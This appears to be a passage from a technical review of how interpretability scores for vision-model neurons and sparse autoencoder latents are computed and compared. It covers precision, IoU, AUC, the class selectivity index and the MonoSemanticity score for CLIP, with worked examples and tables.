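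*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) tests this more directly. For each label that CLIP-Dissect produced, it counts how many images of the labelled concept push the unit above 80% of its maximum activation, then does the same for images of other concepts.

| Unit | Label | Strong activation on images of the concept | Strong activation on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | bathroom | 93% | 44% |
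| 3 | dresser | 95% | 66% |
| 0 | restaurants | 55% | 59% |
| 6 | dining | 7% | 50% |

The paper counts the labels of eight units as confirmed. The "restaurants" unit responds slightly more often to other images than to restaurants, and the "dining" unit responds to half of the images that don't show dining but to hardly any that do. Even the "dresser" unit, which responds to nearly every dresser, is strongly active on two thirds of the images that show something else.

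## Misses and false alarms: when a good label score is not selectivity

The unit that CLIP-Dissect labelled "dresser" misses few dressers but produces a great many false alarms. A score that combines both kinds of error in one number can hide this imbalance, and some widely used scores count only one kind.

### Two dog units

Suppose that a probing set has 10,000 images, 100 of which show dogs, and that, for simplicity, every activation is either 0 or 1. Unit A fires on 50 images, all showing dogs. Unit B fires on 200 images, including all 100 that show dogs.

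| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (*H*): dogs that activate the unit | 50 | 100 |
| Misses (*M*): dogs that don't | 50 | 0 |
| False alarms (*F*): other images that activate the unit | 0 | 100 |
| Other images that don't | 9,900 | 9,800 |

Four scores follow directly from these counts:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{H}{H+F},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{H}{H+M},\qquad F_1=\frac{2H}{2H+M+F},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{H}{H+M+F}$$

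Precision is the share of the unit's active images that show a dog, and recall is the share of dog images that activate the unit. F1 is their harmonic mean. IoU is the same ratio as in Network Dissection, but it counts images instead of pixels. Since F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), F1 and IoU always rank units in the same order.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random dog image activates the unit more than a random non-dog image, with ties counting as half. Half of the dog images activate unit A more than every non-dog image does, and the other half tie with every non-dog image, so the AUC is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Every dog image activates unit B more than all the non-dog images except the 100 false alarms, with which it ties, so the AUC is 1 − 0.5 × 100/9,900, or about 0.995.

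Correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the unit's activations *a* and the concept vector *c*, which is 1 for dog images and 0 for the rest:

$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

The class selectivity index comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), the paper in which Morcos and colleagues reported that selective units contribute little to accuracy. It takes the class with the highest average activation, μ_max, and compares it with the average over all other classes, μ_−max:

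$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

| Score | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.705 | 0.704 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.98 |

Unit A responds only to dogs but misses half of them. Unit B responds to every dog, but half of the images that activate it show something else. IoU, F1 and correlation give the two units almost the same score, AUC is much higher for B, and the class selectivity index is close to its maximum for both.

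### Rare concepts and AUC

AUC barely penalizes unit B's false alarms because it measures them as a share of all images without dogs. The 100 false alarms are only about 1% of those 9,900 images. Precision compares the same 100 false alarms with the 100 hits, so it is 50%. The two measures differ more for rarer concepts, as the table shows for a unit that activates on every image of its concept and on 1% of all other images.

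| Share of images with the concept | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.09 |

The last row is the normal case for a single ImageNet class, which makes up 0.1% of the validation images. A unit can have an AUC of 0.995 for such a class even when 10 in every 11 images that activate it show something else.

Even changing the order of a unit's strongest activations can have little effect on its AUC. If each of unit B's 100 false alarms activated it more strongly than any dog did, its AUC would fall only to 0.99, even though its 100 most activating images would include no dogs.

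### Errors outside the top images

Now suppose instead that dogs activate unit B slightly more strongly than the false alarms do. Its top 100 images are all dogs, and the false alarms begin at rank 101. To a person who looks at the top 10 or 15 images, the unit seems perfectly selective for dogs. The false alarms do not affect SoftWPMI either, because it uses only the top 100.

Unit A's top 15 images are also all dogs, so they don't show its misses either. But unit A fires on only 50 images, so it is inactive on half of its top 100. SoftWPMI would therefore probably score unit A lower than unit B, although only unit B has false alarms.

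Oikarinen and colleagues show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that human ratings of top images in effect measure precision at a very high threshold. (They call this quantity "recall", and call recall as defined above "precision", because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity rather than the unit as a detector of the concept.) Researchers rate top images mainly because it takes less labeling. Precision at that threshold requires labels only for the images above it, while recall requires knowing where the concept appears in the whole probing set. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a measure sensitive to both misses and false alarms.

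### Supposed object detectors

Gale and colleagues measured how much these choices matter in practice. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded 233 units in conv5 and about 5,000 in the two fully connected layers that follow, fc6 and fc7. For each unit, they computed several scores:

- Precision among the 60 most activating images, i.e. the largest share that belongs to one class. Earlier work had called a unit an object detector if this was above 0.75.
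- The class selectivity index.
- Recall at perfect precision, the share of a class that activates the unit more than every image of any other class.
- Maximum informedness, the highest value of recall minus the false-alarm rate over all classes and thresholds. The false-alarm rate is the share of images outside the class that are above the threshold.

In fc7, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a selectivity index above 0.9. But the highest recall at perfect precision in any of the three layers was 0.08, for a monarch butterfly unit with a precision of 0.97 and a selectivity index of 0.9. This means that 92% of the butterfly photographs activated the unit less than at least one photograph of something else did.

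Another monarch butterfly unit, in fc6, appears much more selective at a high threshold than at a lower one. Among its 60 most activating images, 59 show monarchs, but these are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs. The threshold with the highest informedness, 0.82, captures most of the monarch photographs, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above it show something else. Their own numbers imply that this share is at most about 98.7%, because 72 of the monarch photographs do not activate the unit at all, which limits recall to at most 94%.

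This result comes partly from the choice of informedness, which is as lenient towards rare classes as AUC. Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. Under informedness, lowering the threshold to admit 13 more monarchs is worth it even if 7,200 other photographs also pass, because the 13 are about 1% of the monarchs and the 7,200 are about 1% of the other images. F1 would have been highest at a much stricter threshold, but Gale and colleagues don't report it. Their main point does not depend on the choice of metric, since the strict threshold misses 95% of the monarchs.

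They also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The test set had 100 ImageNet photographs from each of 1,000 classes, three of which were classes of bus, so buses made up 0.3% of the images. The table lists five of these units.

| Network and training data | IoU with "bus" | Buses that activate the unit | Other images that activate it | Buses among its top 100 images |
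|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places | 0.15 | 99% | 64% | 45 |
| VGG-16, Places | 0.15 | 99% | 49% | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 0.17 | 100% | 91% | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 99% | 82% | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.08 | 100% | 83% | 58 |

Almost every bus activates these units, but so do many other images. Ranking the units by IoU also gives a different order than ranking them by precision. In the ImageNet version of GoogLeNet, the unit with the highest IoU has no buses among its top 100 images, while a unit with a lower IoU has 58.

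Gale and colleagues conclude that the label "object detector" is unjustified. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection, which calculated IoU on different photographs and on pixels above a strict threshold, not on every image with an activation above zero. ImageNet also gives each photograph a single label, so a street scene with a bus in the background counts as a false alarm. Even so, 45 buses among 100 images is 150 times the rate expected by chance, so some of these units are clearly related to buses. The figures support the weaker claim that buses tend to activate the units more than other things do.

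### The class selectivity index

The class selectivity index is high in AlexNet because many units are at zero for most images, which brings the average for the other classes close to zero and the index close to 1. Gale and colleagues constructed a case in which a unit responds to one image of one class and to nothing else. Its index is 1, the same as if it responded to every image of the class. In another constructed case, all classes activate a unit strongly, but one activates it slightly more. The images that activate it most all come from that class, yet its index is only 0.06.

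A unit can also have a high index for more than one class. When Gale and colleagues recomputed the index for each unit's second-best class, the average in fc7 fell only from 0.848 to 0.831. One unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", although the class with the most images among its top activations was "orangutan". Across all units, the index correlated at just 0.38 with precision and 0.14 with maximum informedness.

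These problems apply to sparse autoencoder latents, which are zero for almost all images and could have an index near 1 whatever they respond to. Raw CLIP neurons pose a different problem, because their activations can be negative and the formula assumes they are not. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), calculate the index after the activation function, where it lies between 0 and 1. Negative values can push it outside this range. For example, average activations of 0.1 for dogs and −0.05 for everything else give an index of 3.

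The name "class selectivity index" is also ambiguous, because *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses it for a different score, calculated from the class labels of the images that most activate a unit.

### Choosing labels by AUC

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, which labels a unit with the concept that has the highest AUC. INVERT can also search for a logical formula, as Mu and Andreas did with IoU. It needs labels for whole images but no outlines, so it also works for units with one value per image. On ImageNet, the concepts are the 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories such as "truck".

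Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output units, whose correct labels are known:

| Network | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| Mask R-CNN, MS COCO | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| FCN, MS COCO | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The large gap in the first three rows is weak evidence about AUC and IoU as formulas. These classifiers have one output value per class and no activation map, but Network Dissection had to compare regions, using masks made from rectangular boxes. In the last two rows, where the networks produce an output for each pixel, the methods perform about equally well. Oikarinen and colleagues later calculated both scores from image labels for the 1,000 output units of a vision transformer, and IoU identified the correct classes slightly better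 than AUC.

AUC also favours narrow concepts. Bykov and colleagues found that, without restrictions, the best label was usually a single class, so they set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. For one ResNet-18 unit, the unrestricted formula lists recreational vehicles, trailer trucks and garbage trucks, covers 0.3% of the images and has an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 0.5%, the formula becomes broader and the AUC falls to 0.92, and with a minimum of 1% it falls to 0.82. The same unit's score therefore depends on the minimum that the researcher chooses.

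The dog example shows why narrow labels score well on AUC. Suppose half of the dogs are poodles and unit B gets the label "poodle". Every poodle still activates the unit, but the other 50 dogs now count as false alarms. The unit's precision and IoU both fall from 0.5 to 0.25, while its AUC only falls from 0.995 to 0.992.

Bykov and colleagues add a significance test, which rejects labels whose AUC could be due to chance. In one example, a poor label has a p-value of 0.35, while the labels INVERT chose have p-values below 0.005. But a significant result only shows that images of the concept tend to activate the unit either more or less than other images do. The search tries 1,473 single concepts, so for a unit unrelated to any of them, about 74 would pass the usual 0.05 level by chance.

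Even when a label has a high AUC, a concept outside the set may explain the unit better. One ResNet-18 unit was labeled "African chameleon" until Bykov and colleagues added 100 images with text watermarks, half of them in Chinese. The label then changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

AUC also depends on how ties are counted. Bykov and colleagues' published formula gives ties no credit, so unit A would have an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, even though it fires only on dogs. Software that gives ties half credit would return 0.75. The choice matters a great deal for latents that are zero on most images, but hardly at all for dense units, whose activations rarely tie.

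### Testing labels on generated images

*CoSy* tests a unit's label on images that a text-to-image model generates from that label. It uses two scores to compare the unit's activations on these images with its activations on a control set of natural photographs. The first is AUC, and the second is the mean activation difference (MAD), which is the difference between the two mean activations divided by the standard deviation on the control images.

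The approach only works if networks treat generated pictures like photographs. The paper tests this in four networks, using 50 generated pictures for each of 50 ImageNet classes. The pictures activated the matching output unit slightly more than photographs did, but the two ranges overlapped strongly. The scores also separated correct labels from wrong ones. For ResNet-18, correct class names averaged an AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, while random names averaged 0.47 and −0.11.

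However, telling a correct label from a random one is an easy test. Labels that are only slightly too narrow or too broad are harder to detect, and generated pictures are poorly suited to detecting the ones that are too narrow. If the label is "poodle", the pictures show whether poodles activate the unit, but not whether other dogs do. The control photographs include other dogs, but too few to affect either score much.

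If the two dog units respond to generated dogs as they do to photographed ones, and the 10,000 images serve as the control set, unit A has an AUC of about 0.75 and unit B about 0.99. The benchmark would therefore rank unit B higher, even though it is the one with the false alarms. MAD has the further problem that its denominator, the standard deviation of activations on the control images, shrinks for units that rarely fire. If a latent has an activation of 1 on four of 10,000 control images and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.02. Responding the same way to just a tenth of the generated images would give it a MAD of about 5, close to the average for correct labels in ResNet-18.

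*LINE* (2026), in which a language model improves a unit's description over several rounds, still uses both scores to evaluate its descriptions. It also generates images of candidate concepts, so its evaluation is less independent of the method than one using natural photographs would be.

### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves. They started from the correct concept for a unit and made the label deliberately worse in two ways:

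1. The missing labels test removes a random half of the concept's labels. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "poodle" for a dog unit.
2. The extra labels test adds the concept to random images until twice as many have it. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal".

A useful score should fall in both cases. For each of 18 scores, Oikarinen and colleagues measured the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did this in eight settings with vision and language models, and repeated the tests on simulated units that match their concepts perfectly. A score passed if this share averaged above 90% in every test. The table gives the averages for real units, with precision, recall and AUC named as in the dog example.

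| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails: accepts broad labels |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails: accepts narrow labels |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails: accepts narrow labels |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails: accepts narrow labels |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails both |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
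| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

In the simulations, most failures come from rare concepts. When a unit matches its concept perfectly, removing half of the labels lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5, no matter how common the concept is. The same change lowers AUC by 0.026 if the concept appears in 10% of the images, by 0.0025 at 1% and by 0.0003 at 0.1%. The effect of removing labels is mathematical, so it applies to any kind of unit.

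The sampling of images matters too. Correlation failed the extra labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it from 25 top images and 25 random ones, a common shortcut for language models, because such a small sample leaves out most of the false alarms.

IoU passes on average, but not in every setting. On the output units of a network trained on Places365, IoU fell for only 57% of units when labels were missing, while correlation fell for more than 97% of units in all eight settings and both tests. IoU also had an advantage in the two settings with hidden units, because these units have no known concept and Oikarinen and colleagues used the concept with the highest IoU as the correct one.

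WPMI is borderline because its result depends on λ, the weight on its penalty for common concepts. Its first term uses only the unit's active images, where extra labels can only help, so adding labels lowers the score only if the penalty is large enough. In three of the eight settings, adding labels lowered the score for no unit. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test SoftWPMI, but the result applies to it indirectly, since SoftWPMI also leaves out images outside the top ones and relies on its prior to reject broad words.

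A second experiment measured how well each score separates correct pairs of unit and concept from incorrect pairs by giving the correct ones higher values, with 1 meaning perfect separation. Over ten settings, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU and F1 0.81, WPMI 0.80, AUC 0.76 and precision 0.67. With the 1,000 output units of an ImageNet classifier and its 1,000 class names, precision and IoU both reached 0.999. Adding 400 units and concepts for broader categories reduced IoU to 0.88 and precision to 0.08. Naming output units from a list of class names, as in the main test of CLIP-Dissect, is therefore too easy a test to expose a score that gives high values to overly broad labels.

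### What a ranking of units requires

The sanity checks compare a good and a bad label for the same unit. A score has to meet stricter conditions to rank different units by selectivity, because even IoU, which passes the checks, cannot distinguish unit A from unit B. The score has to count misses and false alarms over the whole probing set, and a ranking should report precision and recall separately. Precision measures how exclusively a unit responds to the concept, and recall measures how much of the concept it covers.

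Labelling every image by hand is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers can label a larger share of the highly activating images than of the others if they correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. Unit A is inactive on 9,950 images, 50 of which show dogs, so a random sample of 1,000 of these inactive images would contain only about five dog images. If the sample happened to contain three or seven instead, the estimated recall would be about 0.6 or 0.4, respectively.

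The rule for setting the threshold must also be fair to both sparse and dense units. Suppose a latent fires on 4 of the 10,000 images, all dogs, and has an IoU of 0.04 with "dog". A dense neuron that is above zero on 5,000 images, including every dog, has an IoU of 0.02. If only the neuron's top 100 images count as active and 60 of them show dogs, its IoU rises to 0.43, so the choice of threshold determines which unit ranks higher. One solution is to choose the best threshold for each unit on one set of images and calculate the score on another. Another is to use the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. When the unit's activation was used to detect the concept, this score passed the sanity checks on real units and failed on simulated ones only when half of all images contained the concept.

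Comparing units with different labels also requires a common baseline. A precision of 0.5 is 50 times chance for a concept in 1% of the images, but only twice chance for one in 25%. Correlation is easier to compare across concepts because its expected value is zero for unrelated units at any frequency. But its maximum is also lower when a unit fires much less often than its concept appears. For example, the latent that fires on four dogs cannot have a correlation above 0.2 with "dog".

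That latent may respond to every dog in a party hat, in which case its recall for "dog" is low because the label is too broad. The concept set therefore has to include narrower and broader alternatives, and the probing set needs enough images of each to measure recall. Finally, the score, unlike SoftWPMI, must not depend on the other units in the layer.

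## Scores without labels: how alike are the activating images?

If a latent responds to dogs in party hats, a person can see that its images belong together even when no concept set has a label for them. Similarity-based scores automate this judgement, so a coherent unit can score highly even if its concept is missing from every list, but the score doesn't show what the concept is. The main such score for CLIP is the MonoSemanticity score (MS) from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*.

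### Computing the score

Pach and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a fixed number of top images, because a specialised unit may have ten relevant images and a general one thousands. They use every image in the probing set and weight it by how strongly it activates the unit:

1. An outside image encoder *E* turns each of the *N* probing images into a vector, called an embedding. The default encoder is DINOv2.
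2. For every pair of images *n* and *m*, the similarity *s*ₙₘ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
3. Min-max normalization rescales the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. The weight of a pair is the product of its two normalized activations, so a pair counts fully only if both images activate the unit strongly.
5. The score is the weighted average of the similarities over all pairs of different images.

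In symbols, for unit *k*:

$$\tilde a^k_n=\frac{a^k_n-\min_i a^k_i}{\max_i a^k_i-\min_i a^k_i},\qquad \mathrm{MS}_k=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a^k_n\,\tilde a^k_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a^k_n\,\tilde a^k_m}$$

Suppose a unit responds equally to five photographs of parrots and five of rulers, and to nothing else. Two photographs of the same kind of object have a similarity of 0.6, and a parrot and a ruler have a similarity of 0. The ten images form 45 pairs, of which 20 match (10 parrot pairs and 10 ruler pairs) and 25 are mixed. The score is their average similarity, 20 × 0.6 / 45, or about 0.27. A unit that responds only to the five parrots scores 0.6.

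The weights reduce the influence of weak responses. If the rulers activate the unit only a fifth as much as the parrots do, a parrot-ruler pair has a weight of 0.2, a pair of rulers has a weight of 0.04, and the score rises to 0.41. But a low score doesn't prove that a unit mixes concepts, because a unit for one varied concept, such as stripes, can score just as low.

### Two versions of the formula

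The formula above comes from the published conference paper. An earlier preprint divides the weighted sum by the number of pairs instead of by the sum of the weights:

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a^k_n\,\tilde a^k_m\,s_{nm}$$

This version cannot produce the scores the preprint reports. If a latent fires on a share *f* of the images, only about *f*² of all pairs have nonzero weight, so its score cannot exceed about *f*². A latent that fires on 2.6% of images could score at most about 0.0007, yet the preprint reports a score of 0.82 for the best latent in an SAE with that average firing rate.

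The preprint's formula would also rank some units in the wrong order. With 10,000 probing images, the unit for parrots and rulers would score 0.00000024 and the parrot unit half that, because the first unit has twice as many pairs of similar images. Both versions of the paper report the same best scores for CLIP, which are possible only if the formula divides by the sum of the weights. All MS values below therefore use the published formula.

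With this formula, dividing by the range in step 3 doesn't affect the score, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. Only subtracting the minimum matters. A latent that is inactive on at least one image has a minimum of zero, so normalization leaves its score unchanged. A raw CLIP neuron usually has a minimum well below zero, and subtracting it gives almost every image a positive weight.

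### Results on CLIP

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers of CLIP's ViT-L/14 model, using the CLS token or the model's final output vector. The table gives the average MS for two SAE variants, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, at three expansion factors, with DINOv2 as the outside encoder.

| Layer | Raw neurons | BatchTopK, ×1 / ×4 / ×64 | Matryoshka, ×1 / ×4 / ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0135 | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.03 |
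| 17 | 0.0135 | 0.05 / 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.09 / 0.11 / 0.06 |
| 22 | 0.0135 | 0.14 / 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.23 / 0.18 |
| 23 | 0.0135 | 0.15 / 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.22 / 0.12 |
| Final output | 0.0135 | 0.12 / 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.23 / 0.13 |

Latents from the final output average between 0.12 and 0.23, about nine to seventeen times the value for raw neurons. An SAE with an expansion factor of 1 already has much of this advantage, so the advantage does not depend on having more latents than neurons. In the Matryoshka SAE of that size, about 90% of latents score higher than the raw neurons.

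The averages are still far below the scores of the paper's best examples, such as the latents with an MS of 0.9 that respond to close-ups of koalas or to hockey scenes. Scores also vary widely within each SAE, with a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.19 for the final output.

In layer 11, the latents are barely more coherent than the raw neurons. The SAE may not have learned clear concepts there, or its latents may respond to colours and textures, which occur in photographs with dissimilar DINOv2 embeddings. The second explanation is plausible because Dorszewski and colleagues found many colour units in early transformer layers.

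The published paper adds three other vision models: SigLIP, AIMv2 and WebSSL. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images and captions. For each model, the best raw neuron in the last layer scores 0.01. Depending on the model, the best latent scores 0.59 to 0.83 with an expansion factor of 1, and 0.85 to 0.92 with a factor of 4.

### Why all raw neurons get the same score

The raw neurons average 0.0135 in all five layers, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002 to 0.0004. This is probably just the average similarity of two random ImageNet photographs as measured by DINOv2, since a score that measured how interpretable each neuron is would be expected to vary more.

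The formula shows why a dense neuron ends up there. If the embeddings *e*ₙ have length one, the similarity of two images is their dot product. For a neuron with many active images, where pairing each image with itself makes almost no difference, the score is

$$\mathrm{MS}_k\approx\left\lVert\frac{\sum_n \tilde a^k_n\,e_n}{\sum_n \tilde a^k_n}\right\rVert^2$$

This is the squared length of the weighted average embedding. If all images have similar weights, the weighted average is close to the plain average, whose squared length is the mean similarity of random pairs.

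The image weights for a raw CLIP neuron are likely to be similar. If its activations follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 50,000 values lie about four standard deviations from the mean. After normalization, the average activation is about 0.5, and two thirds of the images fall between roughly 0.38 and 0.62. An image with average activation therefore has about half the weight of the top image, and tens of thousands of images have weights close to that.

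Even a perfect detector would get the same low score under these conditions. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 images show parrots and that a neuron has a normalized activation of 1 on all of them and 0.4 on everything else. The parrot images account for only 0.25% of the total weight, and pairs of them for about six millionths of the pair weight, so the score stays at 0.0135. If a threshold set the activation on all other images to zero, the same neuron would score 0.6, the similarity between parrot images.

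Results with a different outside encoder support this explanation. When CLIP's smaller ViT-B model replaces DINOv2, raw neurons average 0.4812 in the final output of ViT-L and 0.4811 in the last layer of SigLIP. Both averages use the same images and outside encoder, but the neurons come from two separately trained models. The averages would be unlikely to match so closely if the score depended on the neurons.

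MS therefore barely differs between raw neurons. With DINOv2, the best and worst raw neurons in every tested layer both have scores that round to 0.01. With CLIP ViT-B, the scores in each layer range from 0.47 to 0.50. A neuron whose top images all show parrots can score almost the same as one whose top images are a random mixture.

### How much of the gap comes from sparsity

Sparsity alone does not raise the expected score. A latent that fired on twenty randomly chosen photographs would also score about 0.0135 on average, since its pairs would be random. The latents' higher averages are therefore evidence that their activating images have something in common.

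The raw neurons' low scores are much weaker evidence that they lack a concept. MS measures the similarity of the few images on which a latent fires, but for a raw neuron it covers the whole probing set, which explains part of the gap in scores. A fairer comparison would keep only each neuron's highest activations, for example the top 2.6%, and set the rest to zero before computing the score.

Pach and colleagues also varied *K*, the number of latents active per image, which shows how the score changes with sparsity inside an SAE. *R*² is the share of the variance in CLIP's activations that the SAE reproduces.

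| *K* | Average firing rate | *R*² | Average MS | Highest MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 2.6% | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 6.5% | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

The preprint gives the expansion factor for this experiment as 16, but the results for *K* = 20 exactly match its results for a factor of 1, so the firing rates above assume 768 latents.

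The average score falls by four fifths as the firing rate rises from 0.12% to 6.5%. With *K* = 1, the SAE represents each photograph with about one latent, in effect sorting the photographs into 768 groups. These groups can be coherent, but the code discards more than two thirds of the variance in CLIP's activations. A high MS can thus result from capturing less of what CLIP represents, and Pach and colleagues chose *K* = 20 as a compromise.

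### The highest scores in wide SAEs

The main comparison in the published paper uses the highest score in each layer rather than the average. With BatchTopK, the best latent for CLIP's final output scores 0.57 at an expansion factor of 1, 0.85 at a factor of 16 and 1.00 at a factor of 64. At the largest size, the best score is 1.00 in every layer and for both types of SAE.

These maxima are a poor guide to typical latents, because the average score for the final output peaks at an expansion factor of 4 or 8 and then falls. At a factor of 64, an SAE has 49,152 latents, compared with 768 raw neurons, so it has more chances to contain an extreme one. Each latent also fires on fewer images, averaging about 23 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and many must fire on far fewer. If a latent fires on only two, its score is the similarity of that single pair.

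A score of 1.00 requires nearly identical embeddings, so the best latents in these SAEs probably respond to a handful of near-duplicate photographs. Small samples would also explain why the lowest scores fall while the highest rise. For BatchTopK on the final output, the worst latent scores 0.01 at a factor of 1 and −0.10 at a factor of 64, below the level of random pairs.

Pach and colleagues point out that the number of latents above any given score increases with width. A wide SAE therefore has more coherent latents to choose from, but also many more incoherent ones.

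MS scores each unit separately, so a layer could reach a high average with thousands of near-identical latents that all respond to parrots. Pach and colleagues checked for this in a Matryoshka SAE with 12,288 latents by comparing each latent's top 16 images with those of every other latent. Only about 16,000 of the 75 million pairs had any top image in common, and the shared images made up more than half of the combined set in only 20 pairs. Near-duplicate latents are evidently rare, although two latents can respond to the same concept and still have different top images.

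### The user study

To find out whether MS agrees with human judgement, Pach and colleagues ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 71 raters and 1,000 pairs of units. For each pair, raters saw one grid of the top 16 images for each unit and chose the more coherent grid. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. The units came from the final output of CLIP ViT-L, from two SAEs trained on it, and from an SAE trained on SigLIP.

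The published paper reports 82.8% agreement between the raters and MS, and the preprint reports 79.0%. The table groups the preprint's results by the difference between the two scores in each pair.

| Difference in MS | Pairs | Raters agree with MS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% |
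| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% |

For the largest differences, the preprint's main text gives 93.5% and the published text gives 100%, so 93.5% was probably an error or an earlier result. The 82.8% figure assumes that all differences between 0 and 0.9 are equally common. Agreement was about 81% over the 1,000 pairs that the raters judged.

Agreement rises steadily with the difference in MS, which is good evidence that MS tracks what people see as coherence in the top images. But the overall percentage depends on which pairs are chosen. Pach and colleagues balanced the groups, whereas two randomly chosen latents would often differ by less than 0.1, since most latents have low scores. For pairs that close, agreement was 56% over 126 pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

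Any two raw neurons also fall into that lowest group, because their scores differ by less than 0.01, so the study cannot show that MS ranks raw neurons correctly. Raters saw 16 images for every unit, however dense, so raw neurons and latents were treated equally in that respect. A separate result for pairs of one raw neuron and one latent would be a fairer test of the claim that SAEs are more monosemantic, but the reported figures combine all types of pair.

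The choice of outside encoder made little difference to how often the raters agreed with MS. With CLIP ViT-B instead of DINOv2, they agreed 60% of the time in the lowest group, 100% in the highest and again about 81% overall.

Pach and colleagues designed the study's data as a benchmark for other scores. It consists of three files:

- the 1,000 pairs, with the raters' choices and the MS values under both encoders
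- the 16 top images of each unit, which come from the ImageNet training set
- each unit's activations on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images

Researchers can test a new score under the same conditions as MS by using it to predict the raters' choices from the activations. The same test would also show whether adding a threshold for dense neurons makes MS agree better with people. But the benchmark covers only the coherence of the 16 strongest activations, so a score that also accounts for weaker activations could describe the unit more accurately and still do worse on the benchmark.

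### Dependence on the outside encoder

An encoder is anisotropic if its embeddings cluster around one direction, so that even unrelated images have a clearly positive cosine similarity. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) argue that this makes MS unreliable. They measured anisotropy on Mini-ImageNet, which contains photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, for DINOv3, CLIP ViT-B/32 and BLIP2, which like CLIP connects images with text.

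| Encoder | Mean cosine similarity of image pairs | Variance along the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 2% |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.52 | 7% |

The MS values followed the same order when the three models served as outside encoders, with CLIP giving the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest, no matter which model's SAE was being scored. An MS of 0.5 is excellent with DINOv3 but slightly worse than random with CLIP.

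The results of Pach and colleagues show the same effect. With CLIP ViT-B as the outside encoder, raw neurons average 0.48 and final-output latents between 0.54 and 0.62. The gap looks modest next to the one between 0.0135 and 0.23, but only because the scale starts at a different point. If *b* is the mean similarity of random pairs, a simple correction is

$$\mathrm{MS}_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\mathrm{MS}-b}{1-b}$$

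which gives 0 for random pairs and 1 for identical images. The best average for the final output becomes 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP, so the two encoders agree fairly well about how far the latents rise above chance.

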